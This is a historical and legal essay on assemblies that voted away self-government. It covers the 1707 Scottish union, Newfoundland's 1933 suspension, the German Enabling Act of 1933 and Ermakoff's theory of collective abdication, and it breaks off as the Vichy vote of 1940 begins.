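# Democracies that vote away self-government: enabling acts, militant democracy and eternity clauses

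## What does it mean for a democracy to vote away self-government?

A democracy votes away self-government when its parliament or its voters use their own legal procedures to hand power to a ruler whom they can no longer remove. This is rare, but two of the best-known political collapses of the twentieth century happened this way. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and in July 1940 the French parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution. Both measures passed by wide margins.

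Lawyers and political theorists have proposed two main defences. Under the doctrine of militant democracy, a state may restrict the political rights of people who would use them to abolish democracy. An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that no majority, however large, may amend. Both defences assume that someone can tell a dangerous grant of power from an ordinary one, which is hard because modern parliaments routinely delegate power.

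### The terms

Self-government is a people's standing ability to choose, instruct and replace those who rule it, and to reverse their decisions. The ability is standing only if voters can use it again at the next election. In June 1932, voters in Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, threw out a discredited government and gave the opposition 24 of 27 seats (Hiller 2010, *The Debates of the Newfoundland Legislature 1933*). They could not do so again for many years, because the winners asked London to suspend the constitution.

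Delegation is a grant of power with a limited scope, which the grantor can supervise and take back. A city council delegates when it lets the parks department set opening hours. Abdication is a grant that the grantor can no longer limit, supervise or take back. The French vote of 1940 is an example. Politika's *Abdication and political collapse* lists legislative, executive and constituent powers among those the deputies transferred to Pétain. An enabling act is a statute by which a parliament lets the executive make law in its place. The German law of 1933 is the notorious one, but an enabling act can also be narrow, short and easy to repeal, so passing one can be either delegation or abdication.

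Constituent power is the people's power to make a constitution. Conventions in the American states exercised it when they ratified the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788. The amending power is narrower, because it is a power to change the constitution's text that the constitution itself creates and limits. Congress and the state legislatures used it in 1920 to give women the vote. The distinction matters when a parliament votes to give up self-government, since a parliament that holds only the amending power may have no right to give away the constitution that grants that power.

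A vote can also end a constitution without ending self-government. In June 1958 French deputies gave General de Gaulle a mandate to draw up a new constitution, which ended the Fourth Republic. French voters approved the new text in a referendum and have continued to replace their governments since.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. When Scotland's parliament agreed to union with England in 1707, it declared the Presbyterian government of the Scottish church "unalterable". In 1933 a British royal commission considered whether Newfoundland could lock strict spending controls into its constitution. It dismissed the idea of an unalterable rule as "beyond the bounds of reason" (Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, *Amulree Report*). The commissioners thought a special amending procedure might deter a government from changing the controls,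 but any government willing to follow the procedure could still change them.

### Five questions

Few grants of power carry an honest label. Five questions do most of the work of sorting them.

1. How wide is the grant? Power over one subject leaves the grantor in charge of the rest. Power to make any law at all does not.
2. When does it end? A fixed date is the safest answer, because the power lapses without anybody having to act. A condition ("until the emergency is over") leaves somebody to judge whether events have met it, and that somebody may be the holder.
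3. Can the grantor revoke it? This is a question about law: who may repeal the grant, and by what majority.
4. Can the holder enlarge it? Some bodies may decide for themselves how far their authority reaches, which lawyers call the power to define one's own powers. A holder with that power can undo every other limit.
5. Would the grantor still be able to rule if it took the power back? A parliament may keep a perfect legal right to recall a power and have no staff, knowledge or public confidence left with which to use it. Legal reversibility and practical reversibility can come apart.

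A statute that lets a ministry set food standards, such as the highest permitted level of mercury in tinned fish, is an example of delegation. The grant is narrow. It probably has no end date, but that does little harm, since an ordinary majority can repeal the statute at any time. The ministry cannot enlarge its own remit. If it used the statute to regulate school hours, a court would strike the regulation down. The only doubt is about the legislature's ability to rule. After thirty years, the people who understand mercury in fish all work for the ministry, and the legislators could not write the standard themselves. But they could hire the same toxicologists, and they never stopped governing everything else. The grant would be more than delegation only if several of the questions had bad answers at once.

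### Scotland, 1707

On 16 January 1707, after three months of debate, the Scottish parliament approved a treaty of union with England by 110 votes to 67, with 46 members absent or abstaining. Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Union Achieved* describes how the government got its majority. The government had £20,000 to spend. It also needed the votes of a group of members, many of whom had lost money in the Darien scheme, a disastrous Scottish colonial venture, so it promised the group control of the compensation.

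The Scottish parliament's grant of power was close to total. Article 3 of the treaty, as set out in the *Union with England Act 1707*, provided that one parliament would represent the whole of Great Britain, and Article 18 allowed that parliament to alter the laws of Scotland. The grant had no end date, since the two kingdoms were to be one "forever after". The Scottish parliament could not revoke it either, because it met for the last time on 25 March 1707 and left no successor with a right to undo its vote.

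The negotiators tried to limit the new parliament's power. It could change Scottish private law only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland, and it had to preserve Scotland's highest civil court and its church. But nobody outside Parliament had clear authority to enforce these limits, and later parliaments removed Articles 5, 8 to 15, 17 and 22 of the Act entirely. Much of what they removed was obsolete detail about taxes and duties. The core of the church settlement survives, though they cut some words even from the "unalterable" part.

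So the Scottish parliament abdicated. Whether the Scots lost self-government is less clear, because they received seats in the parliament that now ruled them. They had 45 members in the House of Commons and 16 peers, whom the Scottish peers elected from among themselves. History of Parliament's *England, Scotland and the Treaty of Union, 1706-08* (2026) puts the old Scottish parliament's theoretical membership at 302. Opponents of the union wanted a general election in Scotland to fill the 45 places, but the old parliament chose the first members from its own ranks. This spared the union's supporters the risk that voters would return a hostile majority. Scottish voters had to wait until 1708 to elect their members.

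Those voters were few, and 143 of the old parliament's members were hereditary peers, so Scotland in 1707 was not a democracy in the modern sense. But the union still shows what happens when a people merges into a larger electorate. It can continue to choose and replace its rulers, but only together with others who may outvote it, and Scottish members were soon quarrelling with ministers over broken treaty terms. That is a real loss of control, though of a different kind from being ruled by someone no voter can remove.

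Scotland also kept its courts, its church and its own body of law, so when a Scottish parliament met again in 1999, after 292 years, it had many working institutions to take over. But it met because Westminster, which held the power, had chosen to create it by statute.

### Newfoundland, 1933

Newfoundland is the harder case, because an elected legislature in a working democracy asked for its own suspension. Railway building and the First World War had left the country deep in debt. By 1932 the government owed $97 million and could not borrow more because of the Depression, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*. When it proposed to pay its creditors only part of what it owed, Britain and Canada lent it the interest due on 1 January 1933, on condition that it accept a royal commission. No Newfoundlanders were among the commission's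 three members, who were Lord Amulree, a Scottish peer, and two Canadians.

The commissioners blamed a generation of misgovernment and recommended "a rest from politics". Their report came out on 21 November 1933, and the legislature met to consider it on 27 November and closed for good on 2 December. Frederick Alderdice, the prime minister, had promised during the 1932 campaign to look into government by commission. "We know what we give up," he told the assembly, and he asked who would hesitate between self-government and rescue for a half-starved population. The Hokitika Guardian's *Crown Colony* (1933) reported that the small opposition's amendments failed and that the appointed upper house approved the plan unanimously. There had been talk of a referendum, but the British government insisted that Alderdice hold neither a referendum nor an election, so the voters never decided the question.

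The British-appointed governor and a six-member Commission of Government received "full legislative and executive power". London appointed all six members, three from Newfoundland and three from Britain. Hansard (1934), the official record of debates in the British parliament, lists Alderdice among them.

The arrangement was to last until the island was "again self-supporting" and its people requested the return of responsible government, the imperial term for a cabinet that answers to an elected assembly. Neary (1983), in *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949*, points out that nobody defined "self-supporting" or set out a procedure for restoring responsible government. He calls these "critical omissions".

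Members of the British parliament noticed the gap at the time. In the debates recorded in Hansard's *Newfoundland Bill*, the Labour member Aneurin Bevan asked whether the bill could include a way for Newfoundland itself to start the restoration. J. H. Thomas, the minister in charge, answered that such a clause was very difficult to draft, and promised that the government would not lose sight of the point. The critics did win an amendment on 20 December, when the House of Commons changed the bill to suspend Newfoundland's constitution rather than revoke it (Hansard, *Clause 1*, 1933).

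The Commission could not enlarge its own powers. It had to send every law to London, where ministers could have the Crown disallow it. But the British government, which actually held the power, also judged whether Newfoundland had met the condition for getting it back.

Canadian and American military spending during the war revived the island's economy, and in 1941 Newfoundland made the first of a series of interest-free loans to Britain. A country that could lend money to Britain was self-supporting by most people's standards, but self-government did not return. Clement Attlee, who had taken over as the responsible minister, visited in the autumn of 1942 and found that the Commission had done nothing to prepare for it. Newfoundlanders voted only in municipal elections in the capital, St. John's. London decided to delay self-government because it expected the boom to end with the war, did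 not want to disrupt the war effort, and wanted Newfoundlanders serving overseas to have a say.

Attlee's visit also bears on whether the islanders could still have governed themselves. Some witnesses before the royal commission had hoped that a pause would teach people self-reliance. Attlee compared most Newfoundlanders to a man who has sworn off drink, is tired of abstaining, and does not quite trust himself to drink in moderation. That was one visitor's condescending impression, but turnout was low when the islanders finally elected a national convention in 1946 to discuss their future. Experienced politicians were still around, however, as they would not have been after forty years of suspension. F. Gordon Bradley, who had led the opposition in 1933, helped lead one of the 1948 campaigns.

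The convention could only advise. It proposed a referendum between responsible government and continued rule by the Commission, and voted 29 to 16 against adding union with Canada as an option. The British government added it anyway. British and Canadian officials had already agreed privately that union was the island's "natural destiny".

According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums*, responsible government came first on 3 June 1948 with 44.6 per cent, ahead of union with Canada at 41.1 and the Commission at 14.3, but union won the run-off on 22 July by 52.3 per cent to 47.7. Baker and Neary's *So many people in the wrong place* dates the Commission's rule from 16 February 1934 to 31 March 1949. Newfoundland then entered Canada as a province, and its people elected a provincial legislature that May.

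Neary thinks the archives do not support many Newfoundlanders' suspicion of a plot. As he puts it, "to influence is not to engineer". The voters had real choices, and Britain had plans ready to restore responsible government if they voted for it. The change of verb in 1933 may even have helped, since the ballot paper offered responsible government "as it existed in 1933".

Newfoundland's legislature abdicated in 1933, even though everyone involved described the arrangement as temporary. It kept no means of limiting, supervising or recalling the Commission. Newfoundlanders got a vote on their future after fourteen years because Britain, which held power over them, happened to be a parliamentary democracy that could not afford to keep supporting them. Even then, Britain decided which options appeared on the ballot.

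### Coups and slow erosion

A coup can end self-government just as quickly, but in a coup, people with no legal claim to rule take power by force or the threat of it, as the Chilean armed forces did in 1973. In a vote, those who hold the power hand it over and leave a record. Politika singles out parliamentary votes because it is possible to identify who gave up what and how they decided to. The Nazi party tried both routes. After its failed coups of the 1920s, Hitler told a German court in 1930 that the party would now acquire state power legally, with the same aim of overthrowing the republic.

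Pressure makes it harder to distinguish a vote from a coup. Newfoundland's legislators voted under the threat of bankruptcy, and the German deputies of 1933 voted with a Nazi crowd outside the building. As long as members can refuse, and some do, it makes sense to call the event a vote. If the threat is heavy enough, it is a coup, even if the legislature holds a roll call.

Slow erosion has no such decisive day. An elected government changes the electoral rules, fills the courts with loyalists and puts pressure on the press until the opposition has little chance of winning a parliamentary majority. It usually does this through ordinary statutes that the next parliament could repeal. Many political scientists describe Venezuela after 1999 this way. The five questions work badly here because they are designed for examining a grant of power. Each law may look like harmless delegation, or like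 no grant at all, while voters gradually lose the ability to replace their rulers. Erosion can also make a formal vote of abdication possible, since a parliament full of loyalists will pass a bill that a freely elected one would have rejected.

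## How did the Reichstag pass the Enabling Act of 1933, and was it lawful?

The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933, eighteen days after it was elected. Hitler's National Socialists and their coalition partners, the German National People's Party, held 340 of its 647 seats, enough to pass ordinary laws but well short of the two-thirds majority they needed to override the constitution. They made up the difference by arresting opponents and winning over the Catholic Centre Party and several smaller groups. The government then maintained that it had acted legally throughout, and German judges accepted this.

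### Earlier enabling acts

The Reichstag had delegated its power to make law before. In August 1914, at the start of the First World War, it let the council of the German states make any laws that would relieve economic damage while the war lasted. The constitutional lawyer Schneider writes in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953) that the council then made law "like a dictator", often in fields only remotely connected with the economy.

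Two more acts followed in the autumn of 1923, when foreign troops occupied the Ruhr and the currency was collapsing. The act of 13 October let Gustav Stresemann's cabinet take any measures it thought urgent in financial, economic and social matters. It was to lapse if the cabinet or its party make-up changed, and it lapsed within weeks, when the Social Democrats left the coalition. The act of 8 December gave the next cabinet similar powers, and its phrase "distress of people and Reich" reappeared in the official title of Hitler's law.

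By 1933 Germans were used to being governed without parliament. In *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on the Act, Morsey (1992) counts six enabling acts and 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923 alone. The president issued such decrees under Article 48 of the constitution. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and five in 1932, when the president issued 60 decrees.

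### From the fire to the vote

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his cabinet discussed an enabling act that afternoon. Alfred Hugenberg, the German National leader, wanted to suppress the Communist Party first, because he saw no other way to a two-thirds majority. Hitler feared a general strike and preferred a new election. The next day he promised his ministers that it would be the last.

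On 27 February, a week before polling day, fire gutted the Reichstag building. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree, known as the Reichstag Fire Decree. Its first section suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice". The authorities could now exceed the ordinary legal limits in restricting personal liberty, the press and public meetings, and in reading letters, listening to telephone calls, searching homes and confiscating property. The second section let the national government take over the powers of any state government that failed to restore order.

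Both sections of the decree helped to produce the result of 23 March. The first let the police hold Communists and Social Democrats without trial. The cabinet used the second to send commissioners into the states that the National Socialists did not yet run, including Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg. State governments cast the votes in the Reichsrat, the second chamber, so the commissioners also gave Hitler control of that chamber. The decree stayed in force until the end of the regime, and Morsey regards it as the real constitution of the Third Reich.

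In the election of 5 March the National Socialists won 43.9 per cent of the vote and 288 seats, and their partners won 52 seats. The Social Democrats had 120 seats, the Communists 81, the Centre Party 73 and the Bavarian People's Party 19. Five small groups shared the other 14. On 7 March Hitler told the cabinet that the Communist deputies would not appear at the opening of the Reichstag because they were in custody. Two days later Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, joked in a speech that more urgent and useful work would keep them away, and that they would learn it in concentration camps.

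Frick's first draft of the Act, on 15 March, followed the 1923 model and referred only to "measures". By 20 March the draft let the cabinet pass full statutes, including ones that departed from the constitution. Hitler meanwhile courted the Centre Party with promises about the churches, the courts and the states. He repeated many of them in parliament, but the party never received the letter of confirmation it was expecting.

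The Reichstag met in the Kroll Opera House at five past two on 23 March. Hitler's paramilitary forces, the SA and SS, surrounded the building, according to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* places them inside the chamber as well. Hitler assured the deputies that he would need the new power only in a limited number of cases. He ended by telling them to decide for themselves on "peace or war".

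After a three-hour break, Otto Wels, the Social Democratic leader, gave the only speech against the bill. His main argument was that the election had given the government a majority, so it could govern within the constitution and therefore had a duty to do so. Hitler replied that he was asking the Reichstag for something he could have taken anyway. The speakers for the Centre Party and three smaller parties then announced that they would vote yes, most of them with misgivings.

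Schneider estimates that the second reading took three minutes and the third took one. The deputies then voted by name. Hermann Göring, the Reichstag's president, announced 441 votes to 94, which a recount corrected to 444 to 94. The Reichsrat met the same evening and resolved unanimously, without debate, to take note of the bill and raise no objection. Hindenburg signed it on 24 March, and it came into force that day.

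### What the Act said

The Act has five short articles, which German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* gives in English.

Article 1 let the cabinet pass national laws and left the constitution's existing legislative procedure in place. The cabinet's power extended to the budget and government borrowing, the two subjects that parliaments have traditionally controlled most tightly.

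Article 2 let these laws depart from the constitution, as long as they did not affect the president's rights or the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions.

Article 3 in practice took away one of the president's rights. The chancellor would now sign and publish the cabinet's laws, so Hindenburg could not stop one by refusing to sign it. The article also exempted the cabinet from Articles 68 to 77 of the constitution, which set out how parliament made and amended law.

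Article 4 let the cabinet conclude treaties with foreign states without parliament's consent, even where they touched on matters of national legislation.

Article 5 supplied the time limits. The Act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced "the present Reich Cabinet".

The Enabling Act gave the cabinet almost unlimited power to make laws, though on paper it had an end date, a condition and three protected institutions. Nothing in the text stopped the Reichstag from repealing it, but the Act named no court or committee to enforce its limits. The Centre Party had asked for a small committee to monitor the cabinet's laws, and Hitler had agreed. On 24 March he told his ministers that the committee would meet only when the government found it convenient and would have no influence on decisions. When Hugenberg suggested a proper committee of all the friendly parties,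 Hitler objected that such a body would soon try to enlarge its rights.

### The two thresholds

Article 76 of the constitution required two-thirds of the Reichstag's legal membership to be present for an amendment, and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. The Reichstag had 647 members, so at least 432 had to attend. On 23 March 538 deputies took part, so the Act needed 359 votes, and it received 444.

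All 81 Communists, 26 of the Social Democrats and two members of other parties were absent, 109 deputies in total. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says that all 26 Social Democrats were in detention, but Morsey notes that some had already fled abroad.

The first threshold was the greater worry for the government, because opponents could defeat the bill by staying away. If the 94 Social Democrats who voted no had stayed away, 444 deputies would have remained, only twelve more than the quorum, so thirteen more absences would have broken it. The Bavarian People's Party alone had nineteen deputies. Morsey reports that in a trial ballot of the Centre Party's deputies that afternoon, 57 supported the Act, nine opposed it and five abstained. If the fourteen who did not support it had joined a Social Democratic boycott, the Reichstag could not lawfully have voted on the Act.

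Frick had foreseen this danger and proposed a remedy to the cabinet on 20 March. Under a new rule, the Reichstag's president could exclude any deputy who missed a sitting without leave, for up to sixty sitting days. A second rule counted deputies liable to exclusion as present. Since Göring, as president, decided who had leave, he could count boycotting deputies toward the quorum.

The Reichstag adopted both rules at the start of the session on 23 March. In committee, the Social Democrat Paul Löbe had objected that they were meant to make obstruction useless, and the National Socialist who reported to the full house agreed that this was their purpose. The index to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the official record of debates, lists the change under "obstruction". The Centre Party's spokesman thought it safe to vote for the change because some other body would decide whether it altered the constitution,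 but the final vote came that evening, before any other body had time to do so.

Schneider considers the change a plain breach of Article 76, where he thinks "present" can only mean physically present. He argues that the Reichstag abandoned the Weimar constitution when it accepted this rule, before it began to debate the Act. The government did not need the rule in the end, because enough deputies attended, but the rule had already made a boycott pointless.

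Göring also miscalculated the majority the Act needed. He announced that the Reichstag had 566 members, leaving out the Communists, although no law had yet cancelled their seats. The cabinet did that on 31 March, using the Enabling Act. He took two-thirds of 566, or 378, as the required attendance, and declared that two-thirds of that, or 252, was enough votes to pass the Act. By this calculation, the 288 National Socialists could have amended the constitution by themselves. The Act actually needed 432 members present and 359 votes in favour, and it met both requirements.

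### Could the Centre Party have stopped it?

With the Communists excluded, the seat totals put the coalition 38 votes short of two-thirds if all 566 remaining members attended, and 19 short on actual attendance. The other small parties could supply more than 19 votes, although many accounts treat the Centre Party's votes as decisive. German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted* puts the shortfall at 31, which matches neither figure.

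The table shows what would have happened under different conditions. Each line assumes that every other deputy attended and voted as on the day.

| Condition | Present | Votes needed | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes by 85 |
| Centre votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes by 13 |
| Centre votes no, missing Social Democrats attend | 564 | 376 | 372 | Fails by 4 |
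| Centre and Bavarian People's Party vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails by 6 |
| Centre votes yes, all Social Democrats and Communists attend | 645 | 430 | 444 | Passes by 14 |
| Centre votes no, all Social Democrats and Communists attend | 645 | 430 | 372 | Fails by 58 |

The Centre Party could not have defeated the Act on its own by voting no. At least 21 of the 26 absent Social Democrats would also have had to be present and vote against it. On 21 March the Social Democrats had moved for the release of ten named deputies, but even if the Reichstag had agreed, the Act would still have passed.

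The table probably understates the Centre's influence, though, because other parties were watching it. The five deputies of the liberal State Party later told their supporters they had considered the objection that the Centre's decision made their votes unnecessary. If the Centre had voted no, only fourteen deputies from other parties would also have had to switch to no to defeat the act.

The Act's defenders can also point out that 444 votes would have been enough even with every Communist and Social Democrat present. But this assumes that the Centre and the small parties would have voted the same way if the police had not been arresting members of parliament, and nobody can know that.

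### The case against legality

The exclusion of the elected Communist deputies, who made up an eighth of the house, was illegal, and hardly anyone has seriously defended it. Hans Frank, a National Socialist lawyer who chaired the Reichstag's committee for protecting the rights of parliament, later called it an "absolutely unconstitutional" and purely revolutionary act. It is harder to say whether the exclusion invalidated the vote. A French military court decided in January 1947 that it did, holding that the Act came from an unlawfully composed parliament and, by uniting all powers in Hitler's hands, violated the essential conditions of regular government.

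A second objection is that the deputies did not vote freely, because armed men surrounded them, colleagues were in prison and the chancellor had threatened war. Schneider answers that 94 Social Democrats faced at least as much pressure and still voted no. This shows that refusal was possible, but not that the other deputies decided freely. Reinhold Maier of the State Party and his colleagues said they voted yes mainly to keep the country's leadership within the law. They expected that defeat of the bill would set the revolutionary forces in motion.

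The vote in the Reichsrat raises a more technical problem, which Schneider believed earlier writers had missed. An amendment also needed a two-thirds majority there, so 23 of the chamber's 66 votes could have blocked it. The constitution required state governments to cast its votes. In October 1932, the court that ruled on disputes between the national government and the states had held that a national commissioner could not represent a state in the Reichsrat, because he depended on the national government, which the chamber was supposed to check.

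That ruling concerned Prussia, the largest state. In February 1933 a presidential decree nevertheless gave a national commissioner control of the Prussian government's votes. The ousted Prussian ministers went back to court the next day, but they gave up their offices on 27 March and nobody pursued the case. On 23 March a commissioner instructed the delegates who held Prussia's thirteen government votes, and another controlled Saxony's seven. Commissioners therefore wrongly controlled twenty votes, three short of a blocking minority. Schneider could not establish whether they controlled any more, though commissioners were at work in several other states.

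### The case for legality

Lawyers who accepted the Act started from the text of Article 76. Gerhard Anschütz and Richard Thoma, the leading commentators of the Weimar period, taught that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the constitution, including the form of government. The legal theorist Carl Schmitt had disputed this. On Anschütz and Thoma's reading, the Act was lawful whatever its contents, provided the Reichstag and Reichsrat had followed the amendment procedure.

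Schneider tries to answer whether the act was lawful as a lawyer would have done in March 1933. He concludes that such a lawyer would have looked at the number of members present and the number who voted yes. More than 432 members attended and more than two-thirds of them voted yes, so the Reichstag had met the requirements, regardless of how the government had treated the absent members. Hitler's deception of the Centre Party would not have mattered either, since a vote is valid whatever the deputy's reasons for casting it. The German supreme court took the same approach, accepting the majority and disregarding the absences.

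Many lawyers who praised the Act in 1933, however, did not rely on its legality alone. Schmitt called it an expression of the victory of the "national revolution" and cited a 1920 supreme court judgment which held that state power does not depend on a lawful origin. Ulrich Scheuner, another constitutional lawyer, wrote that the Act broke the Weimar constitution and laid the foundation for a new one. Paul Hartmann, writing from Prague, pointed out that if there had been a revolution, it made little sense to prove that the old constitution had authorised it.

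German courts relied on the same idea after the war. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice left open whether the Act had been legal under the Weimar constitution, but held that it had been valid when passed because a successful revolution can create new law.

On balance, the Act was not lawful. The Reichstag's vote met the numerical requirements, but only after the government had illegally removed one member in eight. In the Reichsrat, the government cast votes that a German court had ruled it could not cast. The court had ruled five months earlier, so this objection does not depend on hindsight or a modern theory of democracy.

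The appearance of legality still helped Hitler a great deal. Arnold Brecht, who had represented the ousted Prussian government in the Reichsrat, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have fought for the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and parliament had passed the Act, they believed that as officials they had to obey.

### What happened to the limits

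The cabinet used its new power at once. It passed 218 laws in 1933, 190 in 1934 and 149 in 1935. The Reichstag passed only seven more laws before the regime fell, and two of them extended the Enabling Act.

The first of the Act's limits to fail was the condition that it would lapse if the "present" government was replaced. Hugenberg, who had led the National Socialists' only coalition partner, resigned on 29 June 1933. A similar change had ended the enabling act of October 1923, but this time lawyers decided that Hitler himself defined the government, so it remained the same for as long as he was chancellor.

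On 7 July 1933 the interior minister cancelled the Social Democrats' seats, and on 14 July the cabinet made the National Socialist party the only legal one. The Reichstag survived in name, but from then on it was an audience for Hitler's speeches. Carl-Hermann Ule, a young lawyer, published an article that year arguing that the Act did not allow the cabinet to reduce the Reichstag to an advisory body. He later called his attempt to define the Act's limits futile.

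The clearest breaches of the Enabling Act came in 1934. Article 2 protected the Reichsrat as an institution and the rights of the president, but a cabinet law of 14 February abolished the Reichsrat, and another, dated 1 August, merged the presidency with the office of chancellor. Hindenburg died the next day, and Hitler took over his powers.

On 30 January 1934 the Reichstag passed a law whose fourth article read, in full, "The Reich government may make new constitutional law." The article had no exceptions or time limit, so the regime could argue that parliament had lifted the earlier limits on the cabinet before the cabinet crossed them. But the Reichstag had no opposition by then, because the cabinet had used the Enabling Act to ban every party except the Nazi Party.

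The Act's four-year limit did not hold either. The Reichstag extended the Act for another four years on 30 January 1937. On 30 January 1939, after the annexation of Austria had brought in new members, it extended the Act again, until 10 May 1943. On that date Hitler extended it himself by decree, reserving only the right to have the Reichstag confirm the extension later. Schneider compares this to Baron Münchhausen, the tall-tale hero who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The Allies repealed the Act in September 1945.

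## Why do assemblies vote to give up their own power?

*Ruling Oneself Out* (Ermakoff, 2008) compares the German vote of March 1933 with the French vote of July 1940. Ermakoff, a sociologist, calls such votes collective abdications because a group both surrenders its power and declares the surrender legitimate. He thinks most members did not know what to do and voted yes because they expected their colleagues to. He considers the usual explanations, that members were forced, fooled or privately in agreement with the other side, incomplete or misleading.

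### Fear, error and sympathy

In his essay for Politika, Ermakoff argues against fear as the obvious explanation for the 1933 vote. He notes, as Schneider did, that the Social Democrats voted no under a greater threat than the Centre Party faced. They also still had something to lose, and some considered abstaining in the hope of keeping open an arrangement with the new government. Threats can also make a group more resistant, since people may refuse a demand because they see it as an intolerable attack on them.

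So fear cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still have been a necessary part. In a review of *Ruling Oneself Out*, Evrigenis (2009) considers coercion the most compelling of the three usual explanations, but agrees that fear produces vigorous resistance as often as submission.

The second explanation is that the deputies misjudged Hitler, but the Centre Party's leaders knew well enough which way he would go. Oskar Farny, who had sat for the party, claimed after the war on a denazification questionnaire that nobody in 1933 had known. Yet on 12 February 1933 Eugen Bolz, the Centre politician who governed Württemberg, warned that the Nazis wanted a state that could do anything and in which the individual counted for nothing. In early March Ludwig Kaas, the party chairman, said in Cologne that the Centre would never let one party monopolise Germany. A confidential memo to party officials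 cited the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and mentioned rumours that the Centre would be eliminated too. Ermakoff concludes that deputies who misread the situation did so wilfully, and that many found their reasons after they had chosen.

This evidence rules out ignorance of Hitler's aims, but it is less conclusive against misplaced trust. A deputy could know exactly what Hitler wanted and still rely too much on his promises to the Centre Party, or overestimate the party's chances of bargaining with him later. The party was still waiting for those promises in writing, so some members presumably thought they were worth having.

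The third explanation is ideological sympathy. Some historians argue that the Centre's deputies were half-hearted democrats whose ideal of an ordered, hierarchical society gave them common ground with the Nazis. But several deputies agonised over the Act or opposed it, which suggests that they did not welcome it. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, told his Centre colleagues on the morning of the vote that the Act was "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". Friedrich Dessauer wrote to him a few days later that the decision had been one of the hardest of his life. Joseph Wirth, another former chancellor, opposed the Act in the party's meeting that afternoon, as did Christine Teusch and Helene Weber.

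### How a group settles on surrender

At one of the party's meetings that day, Kaas said that nobody could take responsibility for casting an isolated vote. The vote had to be "depersonalized", he said, and only a united vote could do that. Ermakoff's theory, as he sets it out in Politika, starts from this wish to act as part of a group rather than as an individual.

When someone threatens a group, a few members will resist whatever the others do, and a few will change sides. Most are undecided. They do not want to stand out, because a lone opponent invites retaliation and a lone supporter takes the blame. It is therefore in their interest to act together, even before they know what they will do. Each waits for a sign from the others, but while they all wait nobody gives one, and the group could still go either way.

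Ermakoff describes two ways out of this. In a cascade, some members commit themselves publicly, which leads a few waverers to follow and then others to follow them. If nobody moves first, members have to guess what the group will do. They may sound out colleagues they know or consider how an event everybody has witnessed will affect the others. A waverer who hears no objection from the people most likely to object will probably conclude that the matter is settled. Once the group has acted, its members adopt a shared set of reasons for what they did.

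The sociologist Mark Granovetter formalised cascades in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose an assembly has ten deputies. The first will declare for a bill alone, the second will do so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up in favour. If the second deputy needs two colleagues instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the bill has a single supporter. The two assemblies hold almost identical opinions but reach opposite results, so a lopsided vote is poor evidence of what the members wanted.

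Ermakoff finds the same pattern in a much happier case, the surrender of feudal rights in France. On the evening of 4 August 1789, while the National Assembly was discussing how to restore order in provinces where peasants were revolting, two noblemen moved to abolish those rights. Speakers from the Third Estate, who represented commoners, then attacked feudal abuses so fiercely that the noble benches protested, and the evening could easily have ended in a quarrel. But the duc de Châtelet approved the motions and gave up the feudal rights on his own estates. Other nobles followed, then members of the clergy and representatives of the towns, and by half past two in the morning the Assembly had abolished the old legal order. Afterwards the duc de Biron laughed and asked his colleagues what they had done. Ermakoff considers Châtelet's statement decisive because it came while the other nobles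 were hesitating.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory better explains why a group votes together than which way it votes. If the followers in the ten-deputy example care only about voting with the others, all ten would have opposed the bill had the first speaker declared against it. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010), a critique of the book, refers to this difficulty in its title.

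In the German vote, the members of the Centre Party voted together, and so did the Social Democrats, but the two parties took opposite sides. Wanting to vote with one's colleagues cannot explain that difference. The explanation has to include what each party believed, who led it and what it had been through, and these are some of the considerations the theory was meant to replace.

In *Motives and Alignments*, a reply to three critics, Ermakoff (2010) lists the indeterminacy of the process among the main issues they raised. In his essay for Politika, he treats this indeterminacy as a fact about the events themselves and says that nobody could have taken abdication for granted beforehand, however heavy the pressure. He may well be right, but that makes the theory more useful for reconstructing a vote than for predicting one.

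Ari Adut, one of the three critics, thought Ermakoff gave too little weight to two ordinary motives. In July 1940, many members expected retaliation if they refused, and some saw an opportunity. These motives are hard to distinguish from conformity. A deputy who joins the majority because he doesn't know what to do casts the same vote as one who joins it to get a job, and both may later say they were following their colleagues.

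*Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010) describes the theory as a formal one that can apply to any group, inside or outside a parliament, that faces persecution and must choose between resisting and giving in. This scope makes the gap more serious, because the wider the range of groups, the more the result depends on facts about each one that the theory does not supply.

### France, 10 July 1940

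The French deputies had even less to guide them than the Germans, because their parties had collapsed along with the army. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and won in six weeks. On 16 June the president made Marshal Philippe Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War, head of the government. Six days later Pétain signed an armistice that left the northern half of the country under occupation. The defeat did not require a new constitution. *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2023) points out that France could have appointed a caretaker government, as Belgium and the Netherlands did. But Pierre Laval, Pétain's deputy, saw the defeat as a chance to create an authoritarian regime aligned with Germany and Italy, and he told members of parliament so at meetings before the vote.

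The government called parliament to the spa town of Vichy. Many members were refugees, soldiers or prisoners of war, and fewer than 300 had arrived by 8 July. Those who did struggled to find anywhere to stay or work. "There is no party anymore," Senator Jean-Marie Froget wrote to his daughter on 9 July, the day members first received a draft of the bill.

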